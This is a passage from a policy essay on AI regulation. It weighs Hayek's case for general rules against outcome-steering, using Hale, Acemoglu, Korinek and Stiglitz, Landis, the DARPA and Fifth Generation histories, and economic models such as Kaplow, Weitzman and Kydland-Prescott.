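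Dickinson's proposal also conflicts with Hayek's demand for predictability. Negligence depends on what is "reasonable", a word that Hayek distrusted in 1944. A developer that faces four possible liability rules also cannot tell which one a court will choose. In his later work, Hayek came to value judge-made law more highly because he thought judges follow principles that people already rely on. That is a good answer where cases are common, as with car accidents, but courts have no comparable experience with attacks in which an AI model helped to make a biological weapon.

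Jeffrey Depp goes further in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics. He argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively, and writes that neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge "to determine what AI should become". The Committee for Justice, the advocacy group he works for, describes his position more mildly, saying he does not want a regulatory vacuum. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if no government can regulate AI effectively, modest rules will fail too. A safety law also does not require anyone to determine what AI should become. Legislators can forbid developers to release a model that helps people make nerve agents without any view on what AI is for.

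### Does ignorance count against general AI rules too?

Officials who know too little to direct AI may also know too little to write general rules for it. Dickinson thinks so, and warns that when a legislature acts on a guess, "Error becomes law." He compares AI with alcohol. Researchers have studied moderate drinking for at least a century and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so he sees little hope of wise laws on generative AI.

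Hayek's writings give him some support. In *The Essential F. A. Hayek*, Hayek advises people to follow the rules that experience has shown to work best on the whole, even when they cannot foresee the result in a particular case. Judges have been refining the law of negligence for generations, but nobody has much experience with rules for frontier AI.

Some rules take much more knowledge to write than others. A statute prescribing how developers train their models would require detailed technical knowledge and would soon be out of date. A duty to report serious accidents requires much less, and it gives regulators new information. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, values such duties because regulators cannot act on dangers they don't know about. It adds that the effect of these duties depends on what counts as a "serious incident", so legislators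 still have to exercise some judgement.

A general rule can also lead companies to reveal what they know. The economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, suggests letting each developer choose between submitting to audits and disclosing nothing but paying the full social cost of any harm it causes. A company that knew its model was risky would expect to fail the audit, so it would choose liability, and the regulator would learn something from that choice. The scheme works less well when companies do not understand their own models or could not afford to pay for a disaster.

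Officials who decline to legislate are also choosing in ignorance. Courts would then apply rules that earlier judges developed for other products, and nobody can be sure those rules suit AI. Hayek rejected the idea that a state can refrain from acting, since allowing something also affects what people can do.

His trust in trial and error also assumes that people can recover from their errors. "Man learns by the disappointment of expectations", he wrote in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*. People can learn this way from a badly designed chatbot or a foolish reporting rule, but nobody could undo the harm from a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Ignorance is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but not to go without rules against irreversible harms. It is also a reason to make new rules easy to revise, although Hayek might have objected because he wanted rules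 to last.

### General rules can still be oppressive

Hayek held that laws should be general, certain and equally applicable to everyone. Hamowy objected that laws can meet all three requirements and still leave people unfree. For example, a state could impose a strict religious code on all its citizens, announce it in advance and enforce it equally. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued similarly in 1977 that a legal system can respect the rule of law and still practise racial segregation or religious persecution. A law that required every AI developer to pass all its users' conversations to the police would also be general and known beforehand.

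Hayek had granted much of this in Cairo, where he called the rule of law "only a necessary and not a sufficient condition of individual freedom". Hamowy complains that he dropped the qualification in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Hayek argued there that a rule with no exceptions, even for the authorities, is unlikely to forbid much that people reasonably want to do. This offers frontier developers little protection, because legislators do not train models and would lose little directly from a harsh rule for those who do. Like Hayek's criteria, the four-part test can identify a measure as framework-setting but cannot show that the framework is a good one.

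### Could AI do the planner's job?

The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in Project Syndicate in 2023 whether AI undermines Hayek's case against central planning. Some people hope for "AI socialism", in which a powerful system would process all the information that markets now handle and work out the best use of resources. Acemoglu was doubtful, partly because people in a market create new information as they adapt to change. Dickinson gives the example of buying a house, when he had to decide how much fire insurance he wanted. Nobody, including him, could have known the answer until he decided.

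Faster computers do not solve this problem. Hayek accepted in 1974 that computers could do the calculations, but said the real difficulty was finding the facts to use in them. AI has probably made some of those facts easier to find. People now describe their work, worries and plans to chatbots in ordinary language, so a company or government with access to those conversations could learn a great deal that no statistician could have recorded. This weakens the claim that nobody can collect local knowledge.

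It does not answer Acemoglu's other concern, the power that planners would have. He points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to extract as much grain as possible during a famine that killed five million people.

### A market with very few sellers

Acemoglu thinks AI raises a deeper problem for followers of Hayek, because a few companies may end up centralising information themselves. In 2023 he named Google and Microsoft, and imagined a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He concluded that governments might need to regulate AI to keep decisions decentralised. The field has since become somewhat wider than he feared, but the seven companies with which Epoch AI began its 2025 search are still a small group by the standard Hayek set in 1974, when he said that competition produces its results only among "a fairly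 large number of acting persons".

Dickinson draws the opposite conclusion from the same concentration. The companies hold the most useful knowledge about AI, such as how they adjust their systems and how customers use them, and this knowledge is hard to pass on. Officials who need it have to ask the companies, which have an incentive to recommend rules that they already meet and their rivals cannot. He cites California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators hurriedly passed to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders.

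This is a fair warning about lobbying, but Hayek's argument was different. He thought planners would fail because they could not learn what millions of people knew. A regulator can question a handful of developers, demand their test results and hire people who have worked for them. If the companies mislead it, legislators can respond with penalties and independent tests. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the man on the spot because that man knew the circumstances best. A developer may know its model best, but many of the people at risk are outside the company and have no say in the decision. Hayek warned in 1944 that those most directly interested in an industry are not necessarily good judges of what is best for society. He added that when they strike a bargain, they tend to overlook losses spread over thousands or millions of other people.

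## What is the case for steering outcomes directly?

Most defenders of outcome-steering accept that officials cannot plan a whole economy, but they argue that existing law already pushes AI in certain directions, some of them bad, and that governments have redirected technology before. They also argue that no legislature can write rules for cases it has not foreseen. Critics reply that officials know too little to steer well, that favoured companies will capture them, and that power over individual cases is easily abused.

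### Existing law already favours some results

In the 1920s and 1930s a group of American lawyers, the legal realists, rejected the idea that courts merely apply neutral rules to a private economy. The most relevant version of their argument comes from Robert Hale of Columbia University. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) criticised the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to enforce property and contracts and, with few exceptions, leave the direction of industry alone.

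Hale gives the example of a bag of peanuts. The law forbids everyone except the owner to eat them, even people who could take them without violence, and the owner will lift the ban for five cents. Much the same is true of food, land and machinery. Someone who owns nothing cannot lawfully use any of them without an owner's consent, and usually has to work for wages to get that consent. Hale called this coercion, though he insisted that the word was not a criticism, since workers also coerce employers when they threaten to leave. He concluded that people's incomes depend on how much pressure they can put on one another, and that the law supplies many of the means of doing so. A government that only protects property therefore already influences who earns what and which goods companies make.

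Copyright is a good example in AI. If the law lets developers train models on published writing without permission, they keep money that might otherwise go to writers. If it requires licences, writers gain, but developers with less money may drop out. A legislature that does nothing leaves one of these results in place. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that the US tax code has a similar bias, burdening companies that hire people much more heavily than companies that buy software to replace them.

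The 2026 essay *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that the same logic would make rights over one's own body coercive, because a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. Hale could accept that, since he used the word without moral judgement, but then calling property coercive gives nobody a reason to change it.

Hale also conceded to Carver that someone could consistently believe that markets direct industry imperfectly and that governments would direct it worse. Officials choosing between more soap and more books, he admitted, would "act pretty much in the dark" until economists could measure what people gained and lost. After Hale, supporters of a set of rules have to defend its effects and cannot simply call it neutral. But that does not mean officials should decide individual cases, because a legislature that dislikes the effects of copyright or the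 tax code can change the law for everyone.

### Markets may develop the wrong kind of AI

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that workers often lose out when companies competing for profit choose which technology to use, although economists often assume that these companies will choose the most useful one. Workers can lose out because technology can raise average productivity, which is output per worker, without raising marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Companies look at marginal productivity when they decide whether to hire. A factory that replaces half its staff with robots may double its output per worker and still have no reason to hire anyone.

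Automation can create jobs if it raises productivity enough that other industries grow too, as when early car manufacturing expanded the steel and oil industries. Acemoglu and Johnson contrast this with "so-so automation", such as self-checkout tills, which shift the scanning to customers and save little. They think automation and the creation of new kinds of work roughly balanced each other until about 1970, when automation sped up and the creation of new work slowed.

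With their colleague David Autor, they now call for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine several tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through every step, so the airline no longer needs expertise. Another analyzes photographs and diagnostic data and suggests tests to a trained mechanic, whose experience still matters.

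An airline might buy the first tool even if the second were more productive. Workers who are hard to replace can bargain for a share of the profits, so managers have a reason to make them replaceable. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame AI developers, who already make their money from automation. They think these developers see machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal. Rough estimates in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) suggest that markets substantially misdirect innovation in industrial automation, health care and energy.

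In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) turned the idea into a mathematical model in which each person owns some labour or capital and society chooses among technologies. If the government can move money freely between people, it should pick whichever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. Companies left alone would pick the same technology, but nobody would share out the proceeds. If the government cannot make such transfers, a technology that produces slightly less but leads to higher wages may be the best remaining way to help workers.

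In their automation example, a company makes a product in many steps. Machines do a share *A* of the steps and people do the rest. With *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, output is:

Y = (K / A)^A × (L / (1 − A))^(1 − A)

The owners of capital receive the share *A* of that output, and workers receive the remainder. Output is highest when *A* equals K / (K + L). With 40 units of capital and 60 of labour, the formula gives these results:

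| Share of steps automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

Reducing automation from 40% to 30% gives workers another 8.5 and lowers output by 2.1. Reducing it further to 20% gives them only 4.5 more and lowers output by another 6.6. A government that puts more weight on workers will reduce automation further, but each reduction lowers output by more than the last.

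Korinek and Stiglitz show that officials could get the same result by taxing the technology as by running the factory themselves. The tax is higher if the technology lowers the earnings of people who need the money most, and it becomes a subsidy if the technology raises those earnings. To set it, officials would have to know how each technology affects each kind of income, and the effects can be surprising. In the model, making workers more productive can lower their pay relative to the return on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that this happened in ride-hailing, where apps let each driver complete more trips and demand did not grow enough to keep drivers scarce.

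The economist Joshua Gans makes a related complaint in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. He argues that skills command high pay partly because few people have them, so a tool that spreads a skill may raise some workers' pay and lower others'. Universal schooling lowered the pay of people who could already read, yet it isn't usually called anti-worker. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. A tax on cash machines to protect tellers might have eliminated some of their jobs. The paper is less cautious in forecasting that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will eventually follow. Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction between average and marginal productivity is a reason to doubt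 that forecast.

Gans and AEI also ask which market failure steering would correct. The basic version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model has none, and its argument for steering depends entirely on the government's inability to redistribute. Automating to weaken workers' bargaining position is a better example of a market failure, because managers may accept lower total output in return for a larger share of it.

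Even so, many of the remedies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose are general rules, including equal taxes on labour and software, stricter merger control and legal protection for people whose work trains AI. They also cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get US hospitals to adopt electronic records. Adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade, and officials did not have to choose a supplier. Research grants and public purchasing do require steering, because somebody has to pick among projects. The US government has a lot of influence as a buyer of health care, since its insurance programmes pay for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending.

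Timing also matters. Speakers at a panel that MIT Sloan reported on, including Acemoglu, warned that design choices become much harder to change once an AI system is widely used. In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering helps most where safety nets work badly, and that its benefits grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a certain point the benefits shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. If both claims are right, governments have a limited period, of unknown length, in which to steer AI towards helping workers.

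### Missions and favoured companies

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments create markets as well as correcting them, by paying for risky early research that companies avoid. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that governments helped to fund. She favours missions, in which a government sets a concrete goal, such as landing on the Moon, and pays many organisations to work towards it. An AI mission might aim to detect a particular cancer earlier.

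Acemoglu takes a position between Mazzucato and economists who would leave the direction of research to the market. He thinks that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that something may push them all in the wrong direction. The iPhone example fits either view, because public money came first but companies might have paid for some of the same research later.

Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, gives two reasons why a promising industry may fail to develop. First, a company that tries something new bears the whole loss if it fails, but shares the gain with imitators if it succeeds. Second, some investments pay off only if others are made at the same time. For example, a data centre needs a power supply, but nobody will build a power station without customers. Rodrik wants officials to learn by working closely with business, set measurable targets and stop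 paying for projects that miss them. He doesn't expect officials to know which companies will succeed.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Officials who work with the same companies for years may come to share their outlook, and the companies lobby to keep the money coming. Political scientists call this capture. Carver, in a passage that Hale quotes, thought price regulation would likewise serve "the trusts and the politicians". Acemoglu and colleagues point out that China sets many subsidised companies against each other and that most of them fail. They doubt that American politics could tolerate this, and suggest prizes for results instead of contracts that specify the work. A mission at the AI frontier would also have few companies to choose from, so a government could hardly let one fail without losing much of its programme.

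### Discretion for expert agencies

The American lawyer James Landis made the classic argument for official discretion in lectures at Yale in 1938. He had helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, and was then dean of Harvard Law School. Landis used the history of railway charges in *Administrative Policies and the Courts* to explain why agencies had taken over work from judges and legislators.

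At first, courts decided whether a railway charge was reasonable one lawsuit at a time, so they never had to consider how their rulings affected a railway's total revenue. Several Midwestern legislatures then set maximum charges by statute. But a schedule of charges could ruin a railway, a town or an industry, and the technical work of setting one proved too difficult for legislators, so they created commissions to do it. Legislators would face the same difficulty with AI. They can forbid models that give substantial help with biological weapons, but somebody has to decide which tests count as evidence and replace those tests as models improve.

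Landis thought legislatures, rather than agencies, should settle questions on which large groups of people hold opposing convictions. For AI, a parliament would decide what level of risk the public should bear, and an agency would work out which models exceed that level.

Landis objected strongly to judges who repeated an agency's factual work. In 1920 the US Supreme Court had insisted that courts judge for themselves what a utility's property was worth when its owners challenged a rate. Landis complained that such disputes could take ten or fifteen years and cost millions of dollars. He also cited Justice Louis Brandeis, who had warned in a case about injured dock workers that long litigation favours the side with more money. A large AI developer could afford such a case, and its model would be obsolete long before the case ended.

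Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes described the opposite danger in a 1931 speech that Landis quotes. He imagined an unscrupulous official who would say "Let me find the facts for the people of my country" and care little who wrote the general principles. An AI agency would have that power if no court could question its test results. It could ban a model without changing the statute by choosing a test that the model would fail.

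Cuéllar (2015) adds, in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*, that Landis wanted to protect experts from politicians but did not fully recognise that political pressure also helps make government legitimate. Landis's own expertise did not protect him from industry either. As chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board after the Second World War, he opposed airline subsidies and tried to block the airlines' expansion. The airlines fought his reappointment, and President Truman dropped him. In 1960, when he reviewed the federal agencies for President-elect Kennedy, he complained that constant contact with industry representatives had made regulators see things the industry's way.

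His argument supports steering by an expert body that works under a statute and keeps a record a court can inspect. It gives much less support to a president or minister who orders a model taken offline without giving reasons.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. The machines would use many processors at once and use formal logic to draw conclusions from stored facts. The planners hoped the machines would eventually translate languages and hold conversations. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the project produced five models of its parallel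 computer, one with 512 processors.

The engineers had built working machines, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and AI research later moved from hand-written logic towards learning from data. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) reported that the project had one lasting benefit, training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. The article also described Japan's high-definition television system, which was reaching the market after two decades of development just as some engineers expected digital technology to make it obsolete. In both cases, the planners had committed to one technical approach long before anyone could know whether it would last.

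The American case began better. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, the US government created the defence research agency now called DARPA. Its programme managers have wide freedom to choose people and projects, which makes the agency a clear example of outcome-steering. In 1962 it hired J. C. R. Licklider to run its computing research. Two years earlier, in a paper that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, he had hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly".

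Most computer users at that time handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the result. Licklider funded systems that let many people work directly on one machine, including a project at MIT that started in 1963 with about $2 million. In 1966 Robert Taylor, a later head of the same office, got about $1 million to connect the computers DARPA was paying for, after what he remembered as a twenty-minute conversation with the agency's director. The network carried its first message in 1969 and grew into the internet. Licklider's programme is probably the best historical evidence that a government can steer computing towards tools that help people in their work.

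DARPA did less well when it tried to match Japan. In 1983, partly in response to the Fifth Generation project, it started the Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent roughly $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme produced some useful software but not the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. DARPA also bought so many supercomputers from one young company, Thinking Machines, that competitors accused it of favouritism. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994, after the government cut its purchases.

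In the 1960s, DARPA's managers spread fairly small sums across several laboratories and let researchers work out the details. The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing spent far more on machines that officials had described in advance. This suggests that steering works better when officials choose a direction and leave the method open. But reasoning machines were a much harder goal than shared computers, and both later programmes might have failed under any management. Nobody knows how soon companies would have built something like the internet without DARPA. These examples are also weak evidence of how often steering succeeds, because people remember them for an unusual success and a very public disappointment.

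Both cases concern research funding, so they cannot show whether officials would be good at deciding which finished models are safe to release. A failed research project mostly wastes money, but an official who approves a dangerous model could get people killed, and one who bans a safe model could ruin its developer.

Governments have also lost much of the influence over computing that Licklider had. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, and think this is enough to make a difference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent about three times that annual amount on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A public mission would probably affect uses that companies neglect, such as tools for nurses and teachers, more than it would affect frontier models.

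## When do general rules beat case-by-case decisions?

The arguments so far have come mostly from principle and history. Economists have also put parts of the question into formulas, which help show which facts matter. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

### How often the same question comes up

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. Legislators can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, which settles what is allowed before anyone acts. Or they can set a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, and leave a judge or official to decide afterwards whether a driver's speed was unreasonable. (Standards in this sense are not the technical standards that engineering bodies publish.) A standard is still a general law, since it covers every driver, but like the "safe and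 secure" licence, it leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it.

Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out in advance what good conduct would be. Standards usually cost more to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would call reasonable and the court then has to decide. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if the question comes up often enough. The break-even number of cases is:

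n* = (extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per case)

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether frontier models would help users with biological weapons. Writing a detailed test protocol costs $10 million, while writing a one-line duty to test "adequately" costs $1 million. Applying the protocol costs $200,000 per model, while deciding whether a developer's own tests were adequate costs $800,000. The protocol therefore costs $9 million more to write but saves $600,000 per model, so it is cheaper overall if it covers more than 15 models.

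On administrative cost alone, frontier AI releases seem better suited to case-by-case judgement than to general rules. If seven developers each release two frontier models a year, the regulator has 14 cases a year. A protocol would easily repay its cost if it stayed useful for three years, but not if it became obsolete after one. Models also differ, so a protocol written for chatbots might miss the main danger in a model that runs laboratory equipment. A car regulator, by contrast, deals with many similar vehicles.

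Whether a general rule beats case-by-case decisions depends on what counts as a case. Kaplow included the cost of consulting the law before acting, as well as the cost of deciding disputes. Seven developers might release only 14 models in a year but need to decide hundreds of times whether a malfunction is serious enough to report. A precise definition of a reportable incident could therefore within months save more than it cost to write, while a precise definition of a safe model might never do so.

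### Predictability, favouritism and mistakes

Rules can also improve compliance. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer that knows the test protocol can plan for it before training starts, while one facing a vague duty may learn what "adequate" means only after it has finished the model. If that uncertainty costs 0.3 per model in delayed investment, the saving per case in the example rises to 0.9 and the break-even number falls to 10.

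Bias and capture are harder to measure, but they are also reasons to prefer rules. An official who decides each release separately can favour a national champion, or a company that might later offer the official a job. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard in each case, and the agency knows less about that cost than they do. They will lobby over a general rule too, but they must do so before they know every case it will affect, and their rivals can object.

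Mistakes can make case-by-case decisions the better choice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling the pace of frontier AI, warns that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. Suppose that, because frontier models differ so much, the protocol's errors cause losses 0.5 higher per model than the errors officials would make judging each model separately. The saving per model then falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the break-even number rises to 90. If the extra losses exceed 0.6 per model, the protocol never breaks even.

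Some of those errors come from making a rule too simple. A threshold based only on training compute will misclassify some models, but legislators could add tests of capability and still decide the rule's content in advance. For this reason, Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate choice from when its content is decided. More detailed rules take more work to write, however, and legislators can include only the dangers they have thought of.

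With frontier AI, the harm from errors could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. One wrongly approved model might do more damage than decades of administration would cost. The important comparison is then between the serious mistakes rule-writers would make and those officials would make, and the formula cannot settle it. Officials can examine the actual model, but they may do so in a hurry and under pressure from its developer.

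### Charging for risk or limiting it

A legislature that prefers a general rule still has to choose what kind of rule to set. It could put a price on risk, for instance through a tax, and let developers decide how much safety work is worth paying for. Liability for harm works similarly. Alternatively, the legislature could set a limit that every developer has to meet.

The standard analysis comes from Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result with either tool. In practice it has to guess what safety work costs. If it sets a price, developers do less when the work turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap. That saves money but makes the amount of safety uncertain. If it sets a limit, the amount of safety is certain and the cost is not. Weitzman measured the advantage of prices as:

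Δ = s²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here s² is the variance of the cost shock, which measures how far the true cost of an extra unit tends to be from the regulator's estimate. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how quickly the cost of an extra unit rises as output grows. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because the benefit of an extra unit falls as output grows. A price is better than a limit when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative.

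For example, the regulator might want ten units of safety work from a developer and expect the tenth to cost 10 and be worth 10 to the public. The true cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower, so s² is 4. Each further unit costs 2 more than the one before, so C″ is 2. With a price of 10 per unit, the developer does nine units if costs are high and eleven if they are low, whereas with a limit it does ten in both cases.

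| Illustrative case | B″ | Value of an extra unit at 9 units | Value of an extra unit at 11 units | Δ | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises gently | −1 | 11 | 9 | 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 0.5 | Price |
| Harm rises steeply | −6 | 16 | 4 | 4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −2 | Limit |

In the gentle case, the public loses little when the developer stops at nine units, and the developer avoids an expensive tenth. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong opening hours might be an example. In the steep case, the missing unit would have been worth far more than it cost. Catastrophic risks are probably steep cases, because a small shortfall in safety work could let a model help someone build a weapon, while work beyond what is needed adds little. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Setting a price for flights would be efficient in theory, but too few planes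 would mean disaster, so it is better to order the number required.

He also thought prices could be a "disastrous" choice far more often than limits. If each extra unit of safety costs a developer nearly the same as the last, a price set slightly too low could lead the developer to do almost no safety work.

Limits have a further advantage if safety work costs most for the models that need it most. The most capable models may be both the hardest to make safe and the most dangerous, in which case a developer facing a fixed price would cut back on safety work for those models. Weitzman showed that limits are favoured when costs and benefits rise together in this way. Uncertainty about the benefits that is unrelated to costs doesn't affect the choice, because a regulator who doesn't know how dangerous a model is can set either tool at the wrong level.

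Prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently. When some find safety work expensive and do less, others find it cheap and do more, so the total stays fairly steady. In the steep example, dividing the same ten units among seven developers with unrelated costs would change Δ from −2 to about +0.6, making a price the better choice. But frontier developers use similar methods and chips, so their costs probably rise and fall together. If the costs moved in perfect step, Δ would still be −2. The argument also assumes that one producer's extra work makes up for another's shortfall. That is true of factories polluting the same air, but one AI developer's caution does not undo a catastrophe caused by another's model.

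The formula is an approximation for fairly small surprises in cost, so it should not be used to calculate a tax or limit for catastrophic risk. It is more useful as a reason to treat different AI harms differently.

### A hard limit can still be a general rule

Weitzman wrote about planners who might give each producer its own quota, which would be outcome-steering. A legislature can instead set one limit for all frontier developers and let them decide how to meet it. Such a limit would be strict but would still pass the four-part test.

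*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several limits of this kind. One is a ceiling on the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a ceiling of 1% per company, with outside assessors judging the risk. Another limit fixes the share of computing power that developers must devote to safety research and to customers. The ceiling keeps risk fixed while the delay varies with how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas fixed shares keep development dates fixed and let risk vary.

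A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay, with the limit on delay meant to keep a rival country from taking the lead. Gan shows how hard it could be to keep both promises. In the paper's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without further safety research. Putting all computing power into that research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows for all of development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

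These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They show why a legislature should decide in advance which promise to give up. Otherwise an official would have to choose for each developer as the deadline approached.

A limit on risk is also harder to police than a limit on computing power. Assessors must estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and two competent teams could give very different answers. Inspectors can more easily check how a developer uses its chips, although they still have to decide what counts as safety research. Even if the legislature writes a risk ceiling as a general rule, assessors may therefore make most of the important decisions model by model.

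### Why an authority may want to bind itself

Hayek distrusted discretion largely because officials know too little. The problem Vanberg raised, in which people learn to anticipate official decisions, can arise even when officials are well informed. It comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which assumes that officials understand the effects of their policies and that everyone agrees on the goal.

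"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they expect that protection. If the government could firmly rule it out, they wouldn't build there. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

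They made the argument more general by dividing time into two periods. People make a decision in the first period, and the government chooses a policy in the second. The government treats the earlier decision as fixed, so it ignores how expectations of its policy shaped that decision. The policy it chooses is the best overall only if those expectations had no effect on people's decision, or if that decision made no difference to the public.

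Their best-known application is inflation, using the equation:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Unemployment falls below its normal rate when inflation is higher than people expected. For example, normal unemployment might be 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation might lower it by one point. If people expect no inflation and the government creates 2%, unemployment falls to 3%. Once people come to expect the 2%, unemployment returns to 5%, but the inflation remains. A government without the power to create surprise inflation would have had the same unemployment and stable prices.

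An AI regulator could face the same problem. Imagine a model worth 20 to the public. Building in safeguards before training costs the developer 3 and leaves an expected harm of 2, for a net gain of 15. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 15 and the net gain is 5. Once the developer has finished an unsafe model, approving it yields a gain of 5 and blocking it yields nothing, so a regulator that decides on the merits will approve it. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards to save 3. If a statute barred the regulator from approving any model without safeguards, the developer would build them in, provided it stood to earn more than 3 from release. The public would be better off by 10, although the regulator would have less freedom and no better information.

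Kydland and Prescott wrote that it is "hard to fault" a policymaker who acts this way. But nothing makes tomorrow's officials consider how their decisions affect what developers do today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where no conflicting interests could explain bad policy.

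The argument can also justify protecting developers. After a company has paid for a new safety technique, the public would gain if the government forced the company to share it with rivals immediately. Developers who expected that would do less safety research, so a government might want to commit to paying for such techniques.

A regulator bound by statute might have to refuse a good model because it uses a safer method that the legislature did not foresee. Developers may also doubt that the rule will last, since a legislature can repeal its own law when a popular model is at stake. Exceptions written into the statute, with conditions that a court can check, would reduce the first problem without restoring the regulator's full discretion.

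General rules can also help developers commit to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each would invest more in safety if it could rely on the other to do so. Minimum safety levels for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, so they might ask for regulation. But a minimum set too low can make the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. In some versions of the model, this happens because the first company cuts its investment and the finished product only just meets the legal minimum.

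### Starting with principles and moving to specific rules

Under Kaplow's formula, the right choice can change as regulators learn more. In the bioweapons example, if five years of experience reduced the cost of writing a good protocol from 10 to 4, the break-even number would fall from 15 models to 5. This reasoning fits Schuett and colleagues' recommendation to start with broad principles and move to detailed rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) draws on their work to recommend principles-based duties for frontier developers in the UK.

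The proposal would demand a lot of regulators in the early years. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its model is safe enough. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. Regulators would need the power to correct practices they found inadequate. The proposal covers only frontier developers, and it allows specific rules from the start where people already know what to require, such as which facts about a model a developer must report.

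The sequence depends on more than poorly understood risks and young safety practices. Schuett and colleagues list five further assumptions:

- developers are best placed to improve safety practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules;
- frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

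Most of these assumptions amount to the claim that good rules are hard to write at present, while frontier developers have the resources to work out what a vague duty requires. The assumption about incentives is different because, as the paper acknowledges, it could support either approach. Companies that put profit before safety may interpret a principle in their own favor, but they may also exploit gaps in a detailed rule, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

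The paper would favour specific rules sooner if adequate safety measures already existed, if universities and others could develop new ones as well as companies can, or if legal certainty were a central aim. It also describes how American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements towards broader principles. The early requirements were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and regulators began to shift towards principles in the 1990s. Nuclear regulators had started with more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start with less. The nuclear case still shows that detailed rules can be burdensome and ineffective even when experts write them.

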